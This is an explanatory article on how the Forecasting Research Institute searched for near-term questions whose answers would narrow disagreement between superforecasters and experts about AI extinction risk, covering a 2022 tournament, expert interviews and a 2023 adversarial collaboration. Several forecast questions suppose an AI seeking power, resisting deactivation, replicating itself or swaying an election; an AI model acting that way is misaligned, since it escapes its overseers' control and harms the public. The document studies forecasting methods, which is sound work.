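# Finding the forecasting questions whose answers would most reduce disagreement about AI risk

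## The 2022 tournament that left forecasters divided on AI risk

Informed people disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or near-extinction this century. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk). On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the mean probability of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

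Forecasters usually settle their differences by waiting for the outcome, scoring the predictions, and giving more trust to the people who did well. Nobody can do that for a question about 2100 in time to act on the result. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) named two obstacles in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*: feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and good short-run proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The second obstacle leaves some room for progress, because people could perhaps learn things within a few years that would matter both to those who expect disaster and to those who don't.

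Since 2022 a small group of researchers, mainly at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), has been looking for near-term questions whose answers would most reduce disagreement about AI risk. The search grew out of a tournament in which two well-informed groups argued for months and ended about as far apart as they had started.

### How the tournament worked

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. It covered AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural diseases, and climate. Williams, in a post written with FRI, counts 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding record on short-term questions about world events) and 80 experts.

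The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Only about 30 of the people who answered the main AI questions counted as AI experts.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group to debate and revise again. Finally, every group saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments, and participants could update one last time. Most participants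 spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what other superforecasters and experts will forecast and score higher the closer they come. FRI also offered bonuses to people who both did well at this and wrote persuasive rationales, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The bonuses gave participants a financial incentive to change each other's minds.

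It is unclear whether reciprocal scoring improves long-range forecasts. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, objected in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that it rewarded groupthink and discouraged people from relying on evidence that is hard to put into words. Hadshar reports in another post written with FRI that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of doom. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. The lower estimates might reflect better judgment, but the superforecasters' own high scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

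### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
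| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, nearly 40 times for 2050, and 200 times for 2030.

The smallest of these numbers may be unreliable. In a public survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting under the institute's announcement, thought the answer format would affect practiced forecasters and experts with settled views less. That seems likely, but nobody had yet checked how much less.

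Forecasters can also disagree about how likely a risk is and still agree that it should be a priority. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. Morris, also writing with FRI, recalls that the organizers had expected deliberation to bring the forecasts together, but on the most contested questions people disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. McCluskey did see some convergence on AI risk between the AI experts and the superforecasters. The superforecasters were growing more skeptical over the same months, so the experts must have moved toward them.

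The two sides often agreed about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly little difference. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both forecasts were too late. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reviewed this result and several others on AI. The five-year gap between the forecasts was small compared with the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk.

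### A list of questions that nobody had ranked

FRI had hoped that some of its short-run questions would serve as early warnings, and that participants would revisit their long-range forecasts once they knew the answers. One such question was how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024.

The tournament could not show which answers would make a difference, though. FRI's researchers chose the 59 questions. Experts commented on the list informally, but nobody ranked the questions by how much their answers would bear on forecasts for 2100. The researchers also did not ask participants how their probability of extinction from AI would change depending on how a given question resolved.

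As a participant, McCluskey thought the debate was spread too thinly. He wrote that he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central issues, such as when advanced AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human level. He found few questions that would resolve within the decade and on which the concerned and skeptical groups disagreed. The most promising was the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030, which the skeptical group expected to be $100 million and the concerned group $156 million. But he doubted that learning the answer would change anyone's view of catastrophic risk by much.

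### Ultimate questions, cruxes and conditional forecasts

To rank questions by importance, researchers need a way to connect a near-term answer to a distant one. FRI's later studies use three terms for this. The ultimate question, U, is the distant question that people care about and disagree on, such as whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. A crux, C, is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's probability for U. A conditional forecast is a probability for U given a particular answer to C, written P(U|C) if the answer is yes and P(U|not C) if it is no.

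Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that shows how these fit together. A worried forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some crux will be yes, and a yes would be good news (one could imagine a breakthrough in making AI safe). If it comes, her probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her probability rises to 29.7%. Weighting each conditional forecast by the chance of the corresponding answer returns her to where she started:

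P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

25% = 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7%

This holds for any coherent forecaster, because P(U) is the probability of a catastrophe and a yes answer plus the probability of a catastrophe and a no answer. Her expected change is therefore zero, since a 20% chance of dropping by 18.8 percentage points cancels out an 80% chance of rising by 4.7. She can be sure that the answer will change her forecast, and she can think a rise more likely than a fall, but she cannot expect to end up higher on average, because then she ought to raise her forecast today.

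The rule is most restrictive for people whose forecasts start low. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone at 0.1% would be inconsistent to give more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Similarly, a superforecaster at the 2022 median of 0.38% can give at most about a 13% chance of later reaching the AI experts' 3%. Experts have much more room to expect their forecasts to fall. An expert at 3% could consistently think it 97% likely that her forecast will drop to 0.38%, as long as she expects disaster to look nearly certain in the remaining cases. A superforecaster who doesn't expect to change his mind much is therefore not necessarily being stubborn.

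The rule also helps explain why near-term agreement was so disappointing. Each side's possible later forecasts must average out to its present one, weighted by the probabilities it gives to C happening or not. If both sides give C the same probability, they use the same weights, so the gap between them can't be expected to shrink. Morris makes the related point that if the worried and the unworried expect the same events by 2030, watching those events won't show who is right about 2100. Such a question might still be worth asking, since the answer could change one person's forecast a lot.

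FRI collected a few conditional forecasts in a survey after the tournament. Among the superforecasters who responded, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% unconditionally and 1% if artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor) arrives by 2070. For AI experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. The comparison is loose because the survey worded extinction differently from the tournament. The arrival of such AI plainly matters to both groups, but a condition that may not resolve until 2070 is of little use to people who want to learn something this decade.

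### Why the groups might have failed to converge

Critics of the tournament, several of them participants, often blamed the stalemate on too little engagement. Damien Laird, a participant quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, saw his team's comments and chat messages fall off over the months. In comments under FRI's announcement, others complained about slow feedback and hastily written notes, and one doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted calls. Dropout was also high, at 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts. McCluskey, however, recalled discussion reaching sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, which would suggest that more of the same wouldn't have helped.

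A second complaint concerned the experts. McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, but he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. He also noted that the AI specialists were outnumbered enough to create some mild peer pressure. By his count, the question on AI extinction drew 88 superforecasters, 27 experts on AI and 44 experts on other subjects.

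The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some support for this. It found that those least familiar with the central ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey doesn't establish whether learning the ideas makes people worried or worried people seek them out. But it complicates the complaint about expertise, since many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning and still had little exposure to the safety arguments. Recruiting more machine-learning researchers might therefore not have improved the group's understanding of those arguments.

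Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, confirmation bias. Ideal reasoners should have changed their forecasts after examining the same evidence for months. People who look for evidence that supports their existing views might well not, especially on questions so distant that they will never be proved wrong. Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is consistent with confirmation bias, but also with a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

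In its next round of work, FRI set out to test the critics' hypothesis that the disagreement lasted because participants engaged too little, were the wrong people, or did not understand each other. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, gives three other possible explanations. The groups might expect different things to happen by 2030. They might expect much the same until 2030 but disagree about what happens afterward. Or they might disagree about something broader than AI, such as how fragile the world is, which would fit the tournament's finding that people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and disease. The search for cruxes is most useful if the groups disagree about the years before 2030, because the right near-term questions would then reveal the difference while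 there was still time to use the answers.

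## Conditional trees, 2022 to 2024: asking experts which events would change their minds

From May 2022 to October 2023, in a project separate from the tournament, FRI's researchers asked people who work on AI and existential risk which events would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on the project's 24 interviews and 75 questions, and on an attempt to measure how informative some of those questions were.

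### What a conditional tree is

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that could happen before an ultimate question, U, is resolved. Each event has a yes branch and a no branch, each with a probability, and each path ends with the probability of U given the outcomes along it. The tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a standard statistical tool for recording how the probability of one event depends on others. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the probability that she is infected, and learning that she has also been exposed then multiplies it by 3.5.

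The links do not have to be causal. A falling barometer helps predict a storm even though it doesn't cause one. FRI allowed both causal and non-causal links and did not ask interviewees which were which.

Experts and superforecasters may interpret the same question differently. One of the 75 questions is whether, by 2070, there will still be no AI system that is both generally capable and aligned (roughly, one that reliably pursues the goals people intend for it). If the answer is yes, the experts who rated the question would multiply their probability of extinction by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI at all, which would be reassuring.

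### One hour with an expert

FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each. The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining the exercise and mentioned a $1,000 award for anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions. The expert then gave their own probability for U, the tournament's question about AI causing human extinction by 2100.

Next, the interviewer asked which event by a first date, usually 2030, would raise this probability the most. The expert had to consider the event at least 10% likely. The expert brainstormed for a few minutes, picked the best candidate or combined several, added some detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event had happened. They then repeated the process for a second date and often a third, by default 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly strong warning signs.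 These dates were too late for people who expected rapid progress, so FRI began letting interviewees choose their own.

Interviewers usually asked experts for bad news, so most of the questions are about bad news. If an expert was already very worried, the interviewer sometimes asked for good news instead.

Many experts said the format made them think in new ways, but a few, mostly older professors, wouldn't stick to it, and FRI struggled to turn their answers into questions. Interviewees also tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely but duller ones. The interviewers did not ask how likely each event was, beyond the 10% minimum, and later wished they had. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how informative an event was to the expert who proposed it.

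### Turning a worry into a question

What the experts proposed was usually too loose to settle later, so a team at FRI wrote the final questions. One expert had described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives in some administrative matter, for example by putting them on a blacklist, with significant harm and an inadequate response. In the finished version the answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any one country do at least one of the following:

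- keep 1% of the population from their money, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year
- stop 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

The writers compared these thresholds with existing practice. Felony convictions, for instance, already keep about 2.5% of voting-age Americans from voting.

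The finished question omits the expert's condition that the response be inadequate. The writers tried to remove conditions that made an answer too predictable, so they may have dropped this one on purpose. But without it, a country that suffered such an incident and then brought its AI systems firmly under control would count as a yes, just like one that did nothing.

Will Aldred raised a related objection in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with such a warning shot as without one. The incident would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten leaders and the public into acting, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. FRI replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. It added that those experts might not expect such an incident to provoke a useful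 response, or might think it especially hard to recover from.

The total of 75 questions includes 15 that the report's list marks as never completed, a few of them because they were too similar to other questions.

### Measuring how informative an answer would be

FRI ranked questions by value of information (VOI), which is how much learning the answer to C is expected to reduce one person's uncertainty about U. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

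H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a later study of how well language models find cruxes, write VOI as the entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks a certain crux has a 35% chance of coming out yes, and she would move to 28% on a yes and 15.7% on a no. In base-10 logarithms:

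- her entropy now is H(20%) = 0.2173
- after a yes it would be H(28%) = 0.2575
- after a no it would be H(15.7%) = 0.1888
- the expected entropy is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888 = 0.2128

The VOI is therefore 0.2173 − 0.2128, or about 0.0045.

A yes would be informative, but it would leave her less certain than she is today, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is. She expects the answer to make her more certain only on average, across both yes and no.

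FRI calculates the same quantity in a way that avoids the oddity. For each possible answer it measures how far the forecast would move, using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a forecast moves from p to r, the divergence is

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This is never negative. In the example it is about 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, and weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045 again. The two methods agree because the conditional forecasts must average to today's forecast.

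Rosenberg and colleagues also explain VOI as the improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from knowing the answer to C before she forecasts U. Her log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, so it gets closer to zero as she gives that outcome more probability.

A VOI of 0.0045 is hard to interpret on its own. Learning for certain whether U will happen would remove all of the forecaster's entropy, H(P(U)), so that is the maximum possible VOI. FRI divides VOI by this maximum to get the percent of maximum (POM), which here is 0.0045 / 0.2173, or 2.1%. The base of the logarithm cancels out in the division, so Dai and colleagues' use of base 2 doesn't affect POM.

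POM makes it possible to compare people who start from very different forecasts. No question could have a high VOI for someone who puts extinction at one in a million, because he is already almost certain. He could still find one question much more informative than another, and POM would show the difference. The drawback is that a high POM can correspond to a low VOI. A forecaster at 0.1% has an entropy, and therefore a maximum VOI, of only 0.0034, so a question with a POM of 25% has a VOI of about 0.0009 for him. That is about a fifth of the VOI that the forecaster at 20% gets from a question with a POM of 2.1%.

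### Why a likelihood ratio is not enough

One could rank questions more simply by how strongly a yes points toward U. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of C if U will happen divided by the probability of C if it won't. Dai and colleagues note that Rosenberg and colleagues objected to such measures because they don't account for how likely C is to happen.

The problem is worst for very unlikely events. Under the same averaging rule, an event with a 50% chance can at most double someone's estimate of the probability of extinction, while one with a 1% chance can multiply it by up to 100. Ranking by ratios therefore tends to favor improbable events.

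The table shows three cruxes for a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1%. The numbers in the first row come from one of FRI's superforecasters, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Chance of the event | Probability of extinction if it happens | Likelihood ratio | POM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 111 | 25% |
| 0.005% | 10% | 111 | 0.23% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 | 8.8% |

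The first two events would be equally alarming, but the second is a hundred times less likely, so the forecaster expects to learn almost nothing from it. The third would only double his probability of extinction, but it is far more informative than the second because he gives it an even chance of happening and would rule out extinction if it didn't.

Unlikely events can still score well. The event in the first row has only a 1 in 200 chance of happening, but it accounts for half of this forecaster's total probability of extinction.

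### The comparison with popular questions

FRI wanted to know whether the interviews produced better questions than the ones people were already forecasting. It took ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, chosen mainly by how many users had engaged with them. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, rated these and 13 of the interview questions. Only seven took part in a supplementary survey that covered most of the platform questions. They were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each question.

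The highest-scoring questions from each source were:

| Source | Event | Mean POM |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | By 2050, AI causes more than a million deaths that no human in charge intended, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 6.34% |
| Interviews | By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% |
| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% |
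| Interviews | By 2050, developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $5 million because it has sought power | 1.59% |
| Interviews | By 2030, experts judge that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and could be made cheaply within 70 years | 1.37% |
| Platforms | By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| Platforms | Before 2030, an AI passes the Turing test specified in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | 0.27% |
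| Platforms | Human-level digital intelligence first arrives through emulation of a human brain | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of question were equally informative). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Two popular questions, whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether an AI could generate a good feature film, ranked at the bottom with a POM of 0.00%.

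The two sources also covered different topics. FRI sorted all 75 interview questions and 265 platform questions into four categories, counting a question more than once if it fit several:

| Topic | Interviews | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Social, political and economic | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

Fifteen of the 21 experts named signs related to alignment, and ten named concrete harms. One member of FRI's team compared 31 of the alignment ideas with existing questions on the platforms and judged that those questions mostly or fully covered only two. This was one person's opinion, but it suggests that forecasters on these sites had neglected much of what worried experts wanted to know.

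### How much weight the result can bear

The result depends heavily on how FRI picked the 13 interview questions. The superforecasters gave snap forecasts on the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, while five FRI staff and collaborators stood in for the experts. FRI then kept 11 interview questions, most because they had done well on at least one measure and two chosen at random from the bottom half. It later brought back two that it had eliminated, including the one about a million deaths, which ranked first in the end. The ninefold advantage therefore comes from comparing a shortlist with platform questions that had not been similarly selected for informativeness.

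This probably didn't bias the comparison much for the 2030 questions, because the snap forecasts didn't predict the later ratings. The correlation between the same people's VOI in the two rounds was 0.03. The question about deep-learning revenue scored zero with every rater in the snap round, then came second among the 2030 questions two months later. A shortlist chosen almost at random should be fairly representative of the full set. But the low correlation also raises the possibility that the 20-minute ratings would change just as much if FRI asked again.

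The correlation between the rounds was higher for the later-dated questions, at 0.99, but much of this probably reflects a single rater, who made the million-deaths question score highly both times. For the lower-scoring questions, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

Individual raters also had a large effect on the averages. The 3.55% average for the question about people being shut out of money, voting and so on comes mainly from the superforecaster in the first row of the earlier table, whose answers made it worth 25% of the maximum. Two months earlier, the same person's answers to the same question had implied 1.8%. The average among the other seven raters is about 0.5%, which is still higher than for any platform question. Leaving the question out would reduce the advantage for 2030 only from about nine times to about seven. The 2050 to 2070 result depends much more on one question,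 since removing the million-deaths question reduces the difference from elevenfold to roughly fivefold.

McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that one outlier in such a small group may represent a real faction in the wider population. This is reasonable, but one person can't show how large the faction is. They also resampled the raters to test how stable the rankings were. The question about power-seeking AI did best, ranking above other later-dated questions 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the million-deaths question. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, so concluding that the interview questions were more informative as a group seems safer than trusting their order.

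All of this depends on very small probabilities. The superforecasters' average for AI extinction was 0.25%, and few people have practice telling 0.1% from 0.2%, let alone estimating how such a number would change if something happened in 2050. Many of the forecasters initially contradicted themselves, and the survey had to prompt them to revise their answers. There is little evidence on how well people make conditional forecasts, or forecasts over several decades.

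The forecasts also moved for other reasons. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think events in those months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios could have caused this. These changes were larger than the average superforecaster expected from most of the individual cruxes.

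To get more data, FRI asked the public its ultimate question and four of the most informative cruxes in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series in which forecasters also estimate the probability of extinction given each answer. FRI posted similar questions on Manifold.

### What the platforms were never trying to do

The platform questions were a weak baseline. People write and forecast popular questions because the subject interests them, and nobody had selected these ten for how informative they would be about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that it should not be surprising if a deliberate search for informative questions does better.

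A harder test would compare the interview-based questions with ones written quickly for the same goal. If a few researchers could produce equally informative questions in an afternoon, the interviews would be hard to justify, since the process took two dozen hour-long conversations, eight question writers, and two rounds of ratings. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterward. FRI recommends writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and suggests that language models or paid crowds could do some of the work.

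The choice of interviewees also limits what the study can show. FRI found its experts through its funders, its own contacts and their recommendations. It had hoped for a balance of views, but 13 of the 21 experts put the probability of extinction from AI above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in the tournament had said 3%. FRI added the three superforecasters to include some less worried people. Most of the questions therefore came from the more worried side of the debate, although the headline ratings came from the less worried side.

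That arrangement has a further problem. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, on the forum LessWrong, argues in connection with FRI's similar work in 2023 that people who disagree often see the world differently, and that asking everyone how the same events bear on the same outcome can miss this. The interviews partly avoided the problem because each expert chose the events, but the superforecasters who rated the questions had to judge events that mattered in someone else's picture of the future. It is somewhat impressive that they still found these questions more informative than the popular ones.

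### Informative to whom?

The ninefold figure measures how much eight skeptical superforecasters expected to learn. A separate calculation, the value of discrimination (VOD), measures whether the answers would bring them closer to the experts. A question can be very informative to one side and irrelevant to the other, or it can move both sides in the same direction and leave the gap unchanged.

FRI asked 11 experts to rate questions, but each rated only three or six. They put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, and their preferences were quite different from the superforecasters'. The question of whether there would still be no aligned AI in 2070 scored highest with the experts, at 14.71% of the maximum, compared with 0.37% with the superforecasters. A Metaculus question, whether a machine will match human experts in a broad intelligence test before 2040, came third. It scored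 4.19% with the experts, higher than nine of the 11 interview questions they rated, but only 0.14% with the superforecasters. Only four experts rated the Metaculus question, but its score is reason enough to doubt that the interview questions would have won so clearly if experts had been the judges.

Three questions were in the top half for both groups: the one about people being shut out of money and voting, the one about power-seeking AI, and one about whether AI spending will be high while alignment looks difficult and politicians pay little attention.

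Even so, the superforecasters' estimates would not reach the experts' existing ones. FRI asked seven superforecasters about every combination of answers to four of their highest-rated questions, which is the closest the study came to a complete conditional tree. By then their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. They would multiply it by 10.7, to about 10%, if all four events happened, and by about 0.3 if none did.

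The experts also expected to learn much less from questions that would resolve soon. By their ratings, the 2030 questions were worth an average of 0.63% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for the 2050 to 2070 questions. This difference was one of the few in the study that were statistically significant (p = .043), and it did not depend on any single question or rater. The superforecasters expected to learn about as much from the 2030 questions as from the later ones, so the near-term questions that FRI was looking for were more useful to the skeptical side.

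## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: which answers would inform each side

In April and May 2023, while it was still interviewing experts, FRI organized an adversarial collaboration on the disagreement that the tournament had left unresolved. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100.

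### Who took part and what they did

Half of the participants were skeptics. FRI chose them from people who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had written good rationales. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other half, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them to put the probability above 10%. It found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then through a wider search.

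The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

The study lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics had more to do. FRI asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and its moderators also stepped in on the project's online forum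 when an exchange became combative.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into questions, and asked for forecasts that took about ten minutes each. This produced 33 questions. Each participant then spent about an hour on four questions, most of them reworked from earlier ones. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened. FRI used the averaging rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

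### How far the forecasts moved

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

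Much of this movement may have been a response to outside events rather than to the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who moved gave the policy response as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is the kind of change the organizers were hoping for. A fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Everyone in the study took part in the debate, so there was no comparison group that had only followed the news.

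*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated." As a rough comparison, a larger share of FRI's participants changed their forecasts (15 of the 22, leaving out the typo), but a forecaster can record a change too small for a scholar to mention.

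The study partly tested the critics' claim that the tournament's participants hadn't understood each other. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The lists mostly matched. Both camps reported that skeptics doubt catastrophe because killing everyone is hard and many things would have to go wrong first, and that the concerned group worries because progress is fast and nobody knows how to align advanced AI. The one clear mismatch was the precautionary argument that even an unlikely disaster deserves great care. Skeptics often attributed it to the concerned participants, who rarely made it themselves.

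This is moderate evidence against the critics, as Rosenberg and colleagues conclude. They did the comparison of the lists themselves, and people can list an argument without understanding it well. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. But the skeptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, much of it on the other side's best material, and their median forecast had risen by 0.02 percentage points. A lack of exposure to the other side's arguments therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation for their low forecasts.

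### The questions each side would learn most from

The table gives the main questions resolving by 2030 and their median POM in each group, meaning the share of the maximum possible VOI.

| Event | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more in 2030 | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| ARC Evals or a similar project concludes that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | 0.90% | 1.35% |
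| A panel of top superforecasters gives more than a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| An AI autonomously and intentionally changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| The US and China join an intergovernmental body for AI safety standards with a budget above $20 million | 0.03% | 0.71% |
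| Experts chosen by the concerned group judge that alignment has a theoretical solution that should work | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war with each other for a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their probability of AI catastrophe has halved | 0.00% | 2.43% |

ARC Evals, now called METR, tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The five alignment researchers are Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares.

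The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. Skeptics would respond more to a change among their fellow superforecasters, but even if those superforecasters came to put the risk at 5%, the median skeptic's estimate would rise only to 1%.

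Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating their peers' opinions as evidence. If people whose judgment you trust have become worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. This makes the questions informative, but they don't identify what would have caused the worry. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, so the question about superforecasters was partly about what they and their colleagues would come to think.

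The remaining questions suggest what each side is unsure about. Four of the concerned group's top five are about alignment or dangerous behavior by AI. The skeptics' top questions are about deadly technology and AI visibly seeking power, which fits their arguments, since many of them thought that killing everyone would be too hard and that AI systems wouldn't seek power by default.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups' top questions don't overlap apart from the shared interest in peers, but this depends on ranking by VOI instead of POM. VOI suits the skeptics poorly because their initial forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, and a very low forecast keeps the VOI of any question close to zero. By POM, the ARC Evals question ranks second for the skeptics and in the top five for the concerned group, so both sides expected to learn from it.

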